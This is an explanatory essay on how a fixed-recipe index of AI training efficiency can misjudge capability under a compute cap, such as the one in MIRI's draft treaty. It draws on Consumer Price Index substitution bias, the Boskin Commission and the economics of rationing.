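# Substitution bias in measuring AI capability under a training compute cap

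## Compute caps, effective compute and the fixed recipe

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computation a developer may use to train a single artificial intelligence (AI) model. Caps appeal to people who want to limit AI capability because models have generally grown more capable as developers used more computation to train them, and because an inspector can count computation before a model exists. But computation is only one input to capability, so a developer at the cap can still look for better training data, choose a different model size, or let the finished model work longer on each question.

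Substitution bias is the error that results from calculating an index with a fixed mix of inputs or goods when people change the mix. Economists know it from measuring the cost of living. A price index based on a fixed basket of groceries overstates the rise in living costs when beef becomes more expensive and shoppers buy chicken instead. An index of AI efficiency can have a similar bias. If it is based on the old recipe for making models, and a cap gives developers a reason to change the recipe, the index will give a wrong estimate of what they can build under the cap.

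### How training uses compute

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to predict what comes next in a text. In pre-training, the model processes a huge body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts each next token, while the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the average error, called the loss. In post-training, developers adjust the parameters further, with worked examples or with reinforcement learning, in which the program rewards outputs that succeed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. Using the trained model is called inference, and it does not change the parameters. Current models often write out many steps of reasoning before they answer,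 and every step requires computation.

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) performed over the whole training process. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for decimals. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. For example, an Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). A large training run uses thousands of such chips together for weeks or months.

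For pre-training, a rule of thumb gives the total without any measurement of the chips:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes 2, because the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result. Working back through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about 4 more. The estimate leaves out some smaller computations, but it is usually close enough for arguments about powers of ten.

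For example, DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them on any one token, so N here is 37 billion. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 37 billion by 14.8 trillion gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

N and D enter the formula only as a product, so training a model half the size on twice the text takes the same compute. D is only a token count, so training a model on a trillion tokens of spam takes as many FLOP as training it on a trillion tokens of good textbooks.

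### A cap and a threshold

Most rules that mention training compute use it to trigger other obligations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These obligations don't stop the provider from training a model a hundred times larger. Heim and Koessler defend this use of thresholds as an easily applied first filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny, and argue that compute alone should not settle which safeguards a model needs.

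A cap forbids a developer from using more compute but leaves its other options open, which matters for measurement. The cap has this effect only if it binds, meaning that it is below the compute the developer would otherwise choose.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned about AI beyond human control, published a draft treaty with a true cap in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues of its Technical Governance Team propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would stop work toward artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, until someone can build it safely. Its limits on training are these:

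- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty prohibits any training run.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, it prohibits any post-training run. The main target is models that predate the treaty. Many of those are already public, so nobody can prevent their use, but inspectors could still prevent large modifications.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must report a run in advance, obtain approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and accept monitoring. Below 10²² they need no permission.

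Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can say with confidence what a model will be able to do until someone has trained it, and by then a dangerous model may exist. A developer can, however, calculate a run's FLOP before training starts.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence, and treats this as a reason to set the cap low. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars. That is a little less compute than was used for near-frontier models as of August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which the draft treaty puts at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in line with the estimate above. Frontier models used far more. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty, developers had trained about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025, starting with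 GPT-4. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer who kept DeepSeek-V3's parameter count would have to stop training at about 4.5 trillion tokens instead of 14.8 trillion.

Under the treaty, a technical body may propose new limits, based partly on its own tests of new models. In an emergency, the body's director may change the limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The United States and China each hold a veto on the Council.

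No legal cap of this kind appears to be in force as of early December 2026. MIRI's treaty remains a proposal, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for it does not yet exist. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier AI, but the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

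Companies have been discussing limits of their own. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assesses commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed pre-training loss as a shared measure for future pacing in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve and a list of drawbacks. Unlike a compute cap, which applies to an input to training, a limit on loss would apply to a result.

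### Why a constant cap lets capability rise

If training compute were capped at 10²⁴ FLOP for ten years, researchers would keep finding better algorithms and better data, so the best model anyone could lawfully train would keep improving within the cap. MIRI expects this to happen. Scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate training compute to loss, assume fixed algorithms and data quality, but both are improving quickly. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and thinks the recent pace is faster. This is why the draft treaty restricts some research as well as compute.

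Frontier models already show signs of this drift. In 2024 Heim and Koessler placed the most capable models of the day between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's Chinese technology news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). At least some of the progress since 2024 therefore happened without exceeding the 2024 compute range. McCandlish credits much of the recent gain to algorithms, and Anthropic now recommends that regulators lower the compute threshold for large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. This is one company's account of its own models, and no cap required it to limit its compute, but it is still an example of how quickly a FLOP figure can become outdated.

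A regulator who wants a cap to keep holding capability to the same level therefore has to lower the cap, and has to know by how much. Tests of finished models help, but the regulator must set the limit before training. An index is appealing because it would give the regulator one regularly updated number for how much more a FLOP achieves than it did in a base year.

Whether the cap should fall as fast as such an index is a separate question. Heim and Koessler argue that efficiency progress gives only the fastest rate at which a cap might need to fall. If society gets better at defending itself against misuse, a given capability does less harm, and the cap could fall more slowly or even rise. But a regulator who tolerates some growth in capability still needs to measure how much growth a given cap allows.

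### Effective compute

Researchers usually express efficiency through effective compute:

E = A × C

C is training compute, as before, and A is an efficiency factor that equals 1 in the base year. If a capability took 9 × 10²³ FLOP in the base year and takes 3 × 10²³ today, A is 3. In an essay on software progress, the research group Epoch AI explains the idea with a graph of capability against training compute. A better algorithm or data set shifts the curve to the left, and A is the size of that shift.

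Suppose a regulator holds effective compute at the level that 10²⁴ FLOP provided in the base year. The cap C must then satisfy A × C = 10²⁴, so C = 10²⁴ / A. To use invented values, if A triples, the cap falls to a third, about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP. If A triples again, the cap falls to a ninth of the original, about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

An error in A makes the cap wrong by the same factor. Suppose the index puts A at 3 when the true value is 6 (again an illustration). The regulator sets the cap at 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and a developer who uses all of it gets 2 × 10²⁴ of effective compute, twice what the regulator meant to allow. In general, the cap allows the intended effective compute multiplied by the true A and divided by the measured A.

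Using a single factor for all models is a simplification, since it assumes that the curve shifts by the same distance everywhere. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared a modern version of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at a scale of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. The relevant A for a cap is the one at the cap's scale. If gains grow with scale, lowering the cap also moves developers to a part of the curve where A is smaller, so a factor measured on the largest models would overstate how far the cap has to fall.

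### The fixed recipe and the residual

A fixed-recipe index keeps the base-year pattern of data, model shape and inference use, and tracks only selected technical improvements. A researcher might build one by training small models with and without an algorithm and measuring how much compute the algorithm saves.

A residual index measures the part of existing models' capability gains that training compute doesn't explain, and counts all of it as efficiency. Better data therefore raises the index, as does anything else that improves test scores without adding training FLOP.

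The choice between a fixed-recipe index and a residual index could make a large difference. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data, which a fixed-recipe index would leave out. A residual index would include the effect of better data, but only to the extent that past models already benefited from it, and without separating it from every other cause.

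An unmeasured input is anything that raises capability but that neither the cap nor the index counts. With a FLOP cap and a fixed-recipe index, the main ones are:

- better data, whether from stricter filtering, a better mix of sources, or examples and practice tasks that experts write
- synthetic data, which another model generates, and distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model
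- the shape of training, meaning how a developer divides the same FLOP between parameters and tokens, and how many of the parameters each token uses
- inference compute

The cap counts every FLOP used in training, but it does not account for how dividing the same FLOP differently may yield a more useful model. MIRI's draft treaty leaves inference outside the cap because it defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that an innovation making much better use of inference or fine-tuning would pose a major risk to the treaty.

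An input can use few FLOP and still have a large effect. Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of the compute used for pre-training. They also cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, so the 1% figure is probably out of date, but an index could still miss large gains in capability by leaving out inputs that use little compute.

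Estimates of A come mostly from models whose developers were free to buy more compute and used these other inputs only as far as was worthwhile. A binding cap changes what is worthwhile, because developers can no longer buy more training compute but can still buy better data and longer inference. This raises the question of what happens to the index when the cap itself changes how developers make models.

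## Substitution and quality bias in the Consumer Price Index

Economists have worked on this problem for decades in the US Consumer Price Index (CPI). Each month, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates the CPI from the cost of a largely fixed set of goods and services. This exposes the index to substitution bias, and it can also miss new and better products. In 1996 a group of economists working for the Senate estimated how large these errors were. The BLS then fixed some of the errors, critics disputed some of the estimates, and later data suggested that one of the least controversial estimates had been much too low.

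### A basket of beef and chicken

Suppose a household buys ten units of beef and ten of chicken at $1 a unit, spending $20. Then beef doubles to $2 while chicken stays at $1. The same basket now costs $30, so a fixed-basket index rises by 50%. Economists call this a Laspeyres index:

L = Σ p₁q₀ / Σ p₀q₀

Here p is the price of a good, q is its quantity, 0 marks the old period, 1 marks the new one, and Σ means the sum over all goods. The formula uses the old quantities both times.

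The household cares about how much more money it needs to be as well off as before, and a cost-of-living index measures this. The index is the least the household could spend at the new prices to reach its old level of well-being, divided by the least it could spend to reach that level at the old prices. Calculating it requires knowing how willing the household is to swap beef for chicken.

Assume that the household always spends half its money on beef and half on chicken. The simplest measure of well-being that fits these tastes is the product of the two quantities, so the old basket scores 10 × 10 = 100. At the new prices, the household can get back to 100 with $28.28. It spends $14.14 on 7.07 units of beef and $14.14 on 14.14 units of chicken (7.07 × 14.14 is 100 after rounding). It therefore needs 41.4% more money, while the Laspeyres index rises by 50%, and the gap of 8.6 percentage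 points is the substitution bias. If the household's income rose in line with the Laspeyres index, it would have $30, buy 7.5 units of beef and 15 of chicken, and end up better off than before beef became expensive.

A statistician could use the new basket instead. The 7.07 units of beef and 14.14 of chicken cost $28.28 now and would have cost $21.21 at the old prices, a rise of 33.3%. This is the Paasche index, and it is too low. At the old prices the household could have been just as well off for $20 by buying more beef and less chicken, so $21.21 is too high a base for measuring the rise.

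The Fisher index is the square root of the Laspeyres index multiplied by the Paasche index. Here that is √(1.5 × 1.333) = 1.414, a rise of 41.4%, which exactly matches the rise in the cost of living. The match is exact because the example is simple. In general the Fisher index is an approximation, but Moulton (2018), in *The Measurement of Output, Prices, and Productivity*, explains that it can come close even when nobody knows consumers' preferences. Economists call formulas with this property superlative. Another is the Törnqvist index, which averages the price changes using weights halfway between the old and new spending shares. Superlative formulas need data on what people buy in the new period, and statisticians get those data late.

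The size of the bias depends partly on the elasticity of substitution. The household that splits its spending equally has an elasticity of one. A household that always eats beef and chicken in equal amounts has an elasticity of zero, needs the full $30, and has no substitution bias. For a household that finds the two meats interchangeable, the cost of living hasn't risen at all, because it can buy 20 units of chicken for $20. Even the Fisher index, which rises by 22.5%, is badly wrong for that household.

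The bias also grows more than proportionally with the change in relative prices. If beef had gone up by 10% instead of doubling, the Laspeyres index would have risen by 5% and the cost of living of the equal-spending household by 4.88%, a gap of 0.12 points. Doubling is ten times that price rise and produces about seventy times the bias.

### The Boskin Commission's estimates

Congress had tied Social Security pensions and income tax brackets to the CPI, so an error in the index cost the government money. In 1995 the Senate Finance Committee appointed five economists, led by Michael Boskin of Stanford University, to estimate the size of the error. They had no research budget and relied on existing studies, many of them by the BLS. The Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996) concluded that the CPI was overstating the rise in the cost of living by 1.1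 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. According to the Congressional Budget Office, an error of that size would add $1.07 trillion to the national debt by 2008.

| Source of bias | What the index misses | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-level substitution | Buying chicken instead of beef | 0.15 |
| Lower-level substitution | Buying one kind of apple instead of another | 0.25 |
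| New outlets | Moving to a discount store | 0.10 |
| New products and quality | Better goods, and goods that did not exist before | 0.60 |
| Total | | 1.10 |

The two levels of substitution come from the way the BLS built the index. At the lower level, it combined about 71,000 prices into indexes for 207 groups of items, such as apples, in each of 44 areas. At the upper level, it combined those indexes into one, using weights from surveys of household spending. In 1996 the weights still dated from 1982–84.

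Estimating the upper-level bias involved very little judgement, because the BLS could calculate the index from its own data with both fixed weights and a Törnqvist formula, then take the difference. Most earlier estimates were around 0.2 to 0.25 percentage points a year. The BLS had just produced corrected figures averaging 0.15 for 1988–95, and the commission adopted them to be conservative, though it had not had time to analyse them.

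Substitution bias was harder to measure at the lower level because the BLS had no data on how much people bought of each item within a group. Its researchers compared the official formula, an arithmetic mean, with a geometric mean, which multiplies n price changes together and takes the nth root. For beef and chicken the geometric mean is √(2 × 1) = 1.414, which is correct for a household with an elasticity of one. For everything except housing, the two formulas differed by 0.49 points a year over the thirty months to December 1994. Part of this difference came from the BLS's procedure for bringing new items into the sample, which tied their weights to their prices and so pushed the index up. Repairs in 1995 and 1996 removed 0.24 points, and the commission counted the other 0.25 as substitution bias. That estimate used good price data but assumed an elasticity of one.

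The outlet estimate rested on a single study of food and fuel. When the BLS replaced old shops in its sample with new ones, it treated any difference in price as a difference in service, so it recorded no saving when shoppers moved to a cheaper store. The study compared prices at shops entering and leaving the sample and estimated the bias at 0.25 percentage points a year. Other researchers judged this applied to about 40% of the CPI, which gives 0.1 points for the whole index. The commission thought changes in market share supported the idea that some of the savings were real. Walmart had lower prices and was gaining customers, who evidently didn't think worse service cancelled out the saving.

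### How the commission valued quality

To estimate quality bias, the commission assigned a rate of bias to each of 27 spending categories and averaged the rates using the categories' weights in the index. The evidence varied a great deal. For household appliances and televisions, the commission had decades of model-by-model price comparisons that one of its members, the economist Robert Gordon, had made using *Consumer Reports*. For medical care, it had studies of two conditions. In the study of heart attacks, a CPI-style index of treatment costs rose by 3.3% a year from 1983 to 1994, while an index that counted the extra years of life fell by 1.1% a year. A study of cataract surgery found a similar gap. The commission put the bias at 3 percentage points a year for all doctors' and hospital services. After weighting, those two categories account for about 0.17 of the 0.6 points.

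For other categories, the commission had no measurements. For food, it asked what a shopper would pay to choose from a modern supermarket instead of one from thirty years earlier, and assumed a premium of 10% for most food and 20% for fresh fruit and vegetables. These premiums work out at about 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points a year. For housing, it assumed that air conditioning, better appliances and other amenities had raised the quality of each square foot by 10% in forty years. It assigned a bias of zero to eight categories.

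New products entered the index late. Room air conditioners were in wide use by 1951, but the BLS did not add them to the CPI until 1964. It did not add cars until 1935, according to Gordon in *The Boskin Commission Report and its Aftermath*. Because new products usually become much cheaper in their first years on sale, the index missed most of the fall in price. It also missed the benefit of having the product at all. In principle, economists can estimate that benefit from the reservation price, the price at which nobody would buy the product. They treat the product as having that price before it goes on sale, so its arrival counts as a price cut. The Boskin Commission accepted this reasoning but made no such estimates, and counted mainly specific improvements in quality and the late entry of some major products.

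### The dispute over quality

Few critics objected to the estimates of substitution bias. Greenlees, who ran the CPI programme at the time, notes in *The BLS Response to the Boskin Commission Report* that most economists readily accepted the idea and that the numbers came largely from BLS research. The BLS thought the lower-level figure might be too high, however, and pointed out that patients can't easily swap one medicine for another. The commissioners answered that medicines were an exception with a weight of about 1%, and that an elasticity of substitution of one was probably too low within most groups.

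Most of the criticism was about quality. Boskin, Dulberger and colleagues (1998), in *Consumer Prices, the Consumer Price Index, and the Cost of Living*, list the objections and reply to them. One objection was that the commission had generalised too freely from studied products to unstudied ones. The commissioners replied that assuming a bias of zero for an unstudied product is at least as subjective. We may never know exactly what the jet airliner was worth to travellers, but we know it was worth more than nothing. Their reply seems to show that zero is a poor guess, but it doesn't show that 10% is a good one for thirty years of supermarket variety.

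The BLS also objected that the commission had given it too little credit for the quality adjustments it already made. The commissioners replied that for most categories they had compared the published CPI with independent price data, so their figure included only the bias that remained after those adjustments. They also thought the adjustments were weaker than they sounded. About a third of the items in the sample disappeared each year, and the BLS had to replace them. In most cases it assumed that prices had risen at the average rate for similar goods and treated the rest of the price difference as quality, without examining either item. In *The Boskin Commission Report*, a retrospective written ten years later, Gordon attributes 1.65 of the 1.76 points of reported quality adjustment to this kind of replacement.

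A more practical complaint was that the BLS could not turn such estimates into a monthly routine. For this reason, the commissioners had proposed a second index that the BLS would publish once a year and keep revising as research came in.

Some economists thought the commission had been too cautious. Jerry Hausman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that the delay in adding mobile phones to the CPI had alone biased its telephone component upward by 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points a year between 1985 and 1997.

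If the CPI overstates inflation, people in the past were poorer than the official figures imply, and the gap widens the further back one goes. Gordon challenged the idea of a constant bias by extending this calculation to 1569. With a bias of 1.5 points a year, the median income in that year would have bought 0.8 ounces of potatoes a day and nothing else. Paintings from the period show well-fed people in solid houses, so the bias must have been much smaller for long stretches, or even negative.

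The direction of the bias varied by product. Gordon looked for negative bias, where the CPI understates price rises, and found it in clothing and rent. A statistician who compares only identical dresses misses the price rises that shops introduce with new models. Gordon concluded that the CPI had understated the rise in clothing prices by 1.5 to 2 percentage points a year from 1947 to 1988, and the rise in rents by about 1 point a year for most of the twentieth century. These errors had shrunk by the 1990s, but allowing for them still cut the commission's estimate of quality bias for 1995–96 from 0.6 to about 0.4 points.

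### What the BLS changed

In January 1999 the BLS switched to geometric means for groups covering about 61% of consumer spending, and expected the change to lower measured inflation by about 0.2 percentage points a year. It kept the old formula where people can't easily respond to prices, as with rent, electricity and doctors' services. From 2002 it updated the upper-level weights every two years instead of about every ten.

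In 2002 the BLS introduced a separate chained index that uses a superlative formula, with figures going back to 2000, but it did not adopt such a formula for the CPI itself. A chained index updates the weights each period and multiplies the results together. Because the spending data arrive late, the BLS has to revise the chained index after publication, while the ordinary CPI is final when it first appears. The bureau also improved its treatment of computers, televisions and hospital care, but these changes had less effect on the total. New statistical methods for adjusting the quality of electronic goods made little difference, partly because the goods had small weights.

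Once both indexes were published, anyone could calculate the upper-level substitution bias by subtracting one from the other. The BLS had expected a gap of about 0.15 points a year. Gordon found that it averaged 0.38 points from January 2000 to January 2006, even though the ordinary index used much more recent weights than it had in 1996. According to Greenlees, the gap was almost 0.8 points in 2000, apparently because of extreme movements in energy prices, and about 0.3 in the following years. As the beef example shows, large changes in relative prices would be expected to widen the gap.

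Some of the gap between the CPI and a superlative index may not come from substitution. Lebow and Rudd (2001), in *Measurement Error in the Consumer Price Index*, discuss work by Greenlees showing that random errors in the price samples make a superlative index rise too slowly. Correcting for this reduced an estimate of the upper-level bias for 1987–95 from 0.12 to 0.08 percentage points a year.

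In the year to May 2026, the ordinary CPI rose by 4.2% and the chained index by 4.0%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index CPI MAY 2026* (2026). This gap of 0.2 percentage points is provisional because the Bureau may still revise the chained figure. The gap was also 0.2 percentage points in the year to December 2012.

### How much bias remains

In 1999 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, asked the commissioners what the BLS's changes had achieved. GAO's *Consumer Price Index* (2000) reports that four of them estimated the remaining bias at 0.73 to 0.9 percentage points a year; Griliches was too ill to answer. The four agreed that the switch to geometric means had removed 0.2 points and that quality bias was now the largest part of the total. The head of the BLS replied that nobody could yet produce a reliable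 estimate of the bias.

Lebow and Rudd, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated a lower total bias of 0.6 points, with a range from 0.1 to 1.2. They attributed 0.15 points to the two kinds of substitution and a little under 0.4 to quality and new products. They said they had at least moderately hard evidence on quality for items making up less than 10% of the CPI, and little or inadequate evidence for about 40%. For more than half of the index, they called their quality estimates almost entirely subjective. According to Moulton, a former BLS economist, the version they published in 2003 gave a total of about 0.9 points and included new analysis suggesting a larger upper-level substitution bias.

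In 2006 Gordon estimated the bias at 0.8 points, with about 0.4 from substitution between goods, 0.1 from outlets and 0.3 from quality. Gordon thought that counting the full value of inventions and longer lives would raise the total to at least 1.0. In 2018 Moulton estimated the bias at 0.85. Money and Banking's *Inflation and Price Measurement* (2018) gives the same figure for the CPI and about 0.5 for the price index of personal consumption expenditures, a separate official measure that uses many of the same prices but weights them differently.

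If Moulton is right, the bias fell by only about a quarter of a percentage point in the two decades after the commission reported. The switch to geometric means would account for most of that decline.

### Substitution was easier to fix than quality

The commission attributed 0.4 points of bias to substitution between goods and 0.6 points to quality. The GAO's respondents and Lebow and Rudd also thought quality bias was larger. But Gordon later suggested, in light of the chained index, that upper-level substitution bias in 1995–96 had been 0.45 to 0.50 points, which would make substitution bias larger than quality bias even before adding the lower level. Gordon also thought the quality estimate left out much of the value of new products, however, so it isn't certain which bias was larger.

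Substitution bias was clearly easier to fix than quality bias. In 1998 the commissioners expected that the BLS could remove the 0.4 points of substitution bias in a year or two. They hoped that better methods would remove 0.2 points of quality bias over several years, and thought that some of the rest would never go away. Substitution shows up in prices and spending, so a statistician with data on both can recalculate the index with a different formula. This is also how the BLS discovered that its own estimate had been too low. There is no similar calculation for the value of a better heart operation. Someone has to study the operation and decide what an extra year of life is worth, and then do the same kind of work for thousands of other products.

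A fixed-recipe index of AI efficiency can have both kinds of error. Updating its weights could account for shifts between inputs it already tracks, but not for the value of a new kind of training data that nobody had measured. Substitution bias could also be larger under a compute cap than in the CPI, where it is a few tenths of a point a year, because a cap is a far larger change than the price changes behind the CPI's bias. Shoppers can still buy beef after its price goes up, but a developer at the cap can't lawfully buy more training compute for that model at any price.

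## How a binding cap changes the mix of inputs

A developer at the cap can recover some capability by spending more on other inputs, and how much depends on how well those inputs substitute for compute. Economists have a standard formula for this, and a theory of rationing for buyers who can't buy as much of a good as they want.

### A developer with a fixed budget

Suppose a developer has a budget of 100 for one model and spends 80 on training compute, C, and 20 on all other inputs, X, which both cost 1 per unit. These figures and the results calculated from them below are illustrative.

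A production function relates inputs to output. The version with a constant elasticity of substitution is:

Y = [0.8 × (C/80)^r + 0.2 × (X/20)^r]^(1/r)

Y is output as a share of its level before the cap. The weights 0.8 and 0.2 are the two inputs' shares of spending. Doubling both inputs doubles output. The exponent r equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution.

If compute becomes 1% more expensive relative to X, a developer who wants the cheapest mix raises the ratio of X to compute by about σ percent, where σ is the elasticity. At an elasticity of 2 the ratio rises by about 2%, and at zero it never changes. The formula is undefined at exactly 0 and 1, but it approaches the smaller of C/80 and X/20 as the elasticity nears 0, and (C/80)^0.8 × (X/20)^0.2 as it nears 1.

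Now a cap halves compute to 40, and the developer spends the freed 40 on X, which rises from 20 to 60. So C/80 is 0.5 and X/20 is 3. Output is then:

- at σ = 0, the smaller of 0.5 and 3, which is 50%
- at σ = 0.5, where r = −1, 1 / (0.8/0.5 + 0.2/3) = 1/1.667, or 60%
- at σ = 1, 0.5^0.8 × 3^0.2 = 0.574 × 1.246, or 72%
- at σ = 2, where r = 0.5, (0.8 × √0.5 + 0.2 × √3)² = 0.912², or 83%

A fixed recipe predicts 50% every time. It combines four units of compute with each unit of X, so 40 units of compute can be combined with only 10 units of X, and the other 50 units of X don't affect the prediction.

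When the elasticity is below 1, economists call the inputs complements, and no amount of X can fully replace the missing compute. At 0.5, output cannot exceed 62.5% of its old level, even with unlimited X. At 1, the developer could restore the old output by buying 320 units of X, sixteen times the original amount. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and at 2 about 94 units would be enough.

### The virtual price of compute

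In the illustration, the market price of compute stays at 1 under the cap, but the developer would pay more than 1 for another unit. The virtual price is the price at which the developer would freely choose the 40 units that the cap allows.

The idea goes back to *The Measurement of Changes in Real Income under Conditions of Rationing* (Rothbarth 1941). *Functional Forms for Labor Supply and Commodity Demands* (Deaton and Muellbauer 1981) applies it to labor supply. Someone who wants a job and can't find one has more free time than they would choose at the going wage. Their virtual wage is the lower wage at which they would be content not to work.

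At an elasticity of 1, an uncapped developer always spends 80% of its money on compute and 20% on X. The capped developer has 60 units of X, which cost 60. For 60 to be 20% of spending, total spending would have to be 300, with 240 going to compute. Dividing 240 by the 40 units of compute gives a virtual price of 6, six times the market price.

For other elasticities σ, the virtual price is 6^(1/σ), where 6 is the factor by which the ratio of X to compute rises when X triples and compute halves. A lower elasticity means the developer is less willing to change the mix, so the same change requires a larger price rise. The virtual price is 36 at an elasticity of 0.5 and about 2.4 at an elasticity of 2.

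The imaginary spending of 300 is far above the real budget of 100. In *The Theory of Household Behaviour under Rationing*, Neary and Roberts make up the difference with imaginary income, equal to the gap between the virtual and actual prices multiplied by the ration, here (6 − 1) × 40 = 200. A developer with 300 to spend and a compute price of 6 would buy exactly what the capped developer buys with 100, so an economist can analyse a cap with the ordinary theory of free choice. Earlier results covered only rations that barely bind, so they would be little help with a cap that halves compute.

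Podkaminer (1984), in *A Generalized Theory of Household Behavior under Rationing*, objects that people are usually free to buy less than their ration, so the economist must first work out which limits bind. Podkaminer also argues that virtual prices need not be unique when several goods are rationed. Neither problem arises in the illustration, which has one capped input and a developer who uses the whole allowance. The problem of non-unique prices could arise under a rule like MIRI's draft treaty, which limits post-training separately.

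In *Measuring inflation under rationing*, Starzec and Gardes (2014) estimated virtual prices for Poland under central planning, when shops sold food at low official prices but often ran short of it. The virtual price of food was almost five times the official price in 1965 and still nearly three times in 1980, by their estimates. Official prices had barely moved until the end of the 1960s, so an index built on them hardly reflected the shortage. The estimates depend on an assumed form of demand and on treating only food and clothing as rationed, which Starzec and Gardes call somewhat arbitrary.

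### If the budget shrinks

The developer in the illustration spends all the freed money on X. If it returned the 40 to investors instead, its budget would fall to 60 and X would stay at 20.

| Elasticity | Output, budget of 100 | Virtual price | Output, budget of 60 | Virtual price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | none | 50% | none |
| 0.5 | 60% | 36 | 56% | 4 |
| 1 | 72% | 6 | 57% | 2 |
| 2 | 83% | 2.4 | 59% | 1.4 |

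Most of the recovery disappears, and the elasticity matters much less. If the budget falls to 50, the developer would choose 40 units of compute and 10 of X even without a cap, so the cap no longer binds. The virtual price returns to 1, and the fixed recipe's prediction of 50% is correct.

It isn't obvious which case is more realistic. At an elasticity of 1 and a budget of 100, the last unit of X adds only about a quarter as much output as it did before the cap. That is a reason to spend less, unless customers will pay more for each improvement or a rival is spending heavily too.

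Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, analyse the opposite case, a company with plenty of compute but limited data. In their model, when chips become cheaper, the company trains an LLM of the same size and keeps the savings instead of spending them to get around the data limit. But Hao and Merrill assume that parameters and training tokens are perfect complements, with an elasticity of substitution of zero, which rules out the kind of substitution that matters here.

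### The recipe as a basket

The old recipe corresponds to the fixed basket, the virtual price of compute to the new price of beef, and a level of capability to a standard of living. At an elasticity of 1, the cap affects the developer's choices in the same way as a rise in the price of compute from 1 to 6, combined with the extra income described above. At those prices, the old recipe would cost 80 × 6 + 20 = 500, but the developer could get the old output for as little as 419 by using less compute and more X. A fixed basket overstates the cost of a standard of living for the same reason.

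A regulator wants to know about FLOP rather than money, and the fixed recipe also overstates the FLOP needed. It implies that 72% of the old output takes about 57 units of compute, which is 43% more than the 40 units the capped developer uses to reach that level of capability.

### Where the analogy fails

A statistician measuring the cost of living can see prices change, but a cap might not raise the market price of compute, which could even fall as developers buy less. The Fisher index, the remedy that worked for the CPI, therefore fails here. It comes close to the truth when people choose freely at the prices in the formula, and a capped developer can't. The developer still spends 100 at unchanged prices, so a Fisher index of inputs would show no change in output, when at an elasticity of 1 output has fallen by 28%. At market prices, the fixed recipe overstates the fall in output and the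 Fisher index understates it.

Using the virtual price would help, but it can't be looked up. It has to be calculated from the elasticity, which is the main unknown. Economists also can't estimate the elasticity by comparing the new mix with market prices, because the cap changes the mix even when prices stay the same. *Estimating demand elasticities under rationing* (2014), a study of the United Kingdom after the Second World War, found that estimates of substitution were misleading when they ignored rationing. Estimates that used virtual prices were similar to those from before the war. This is encouraging for the method, although the researchers had data on ordinary pre-war shopping for comparison.

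A binding cap also makes spending shares an unreliable measure of an input's effect on output. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual rule that when a company minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage gain in output from 1% more of that input. Before the cap, compute has 80% of spending, and 1% more compute raises output by 0.8%. After the cap, at an elasticity of 1, compute's share falls to 40%, but 1% more compute would still raise output by 0.8%. The new share therefore understates compute's effect on output by half.

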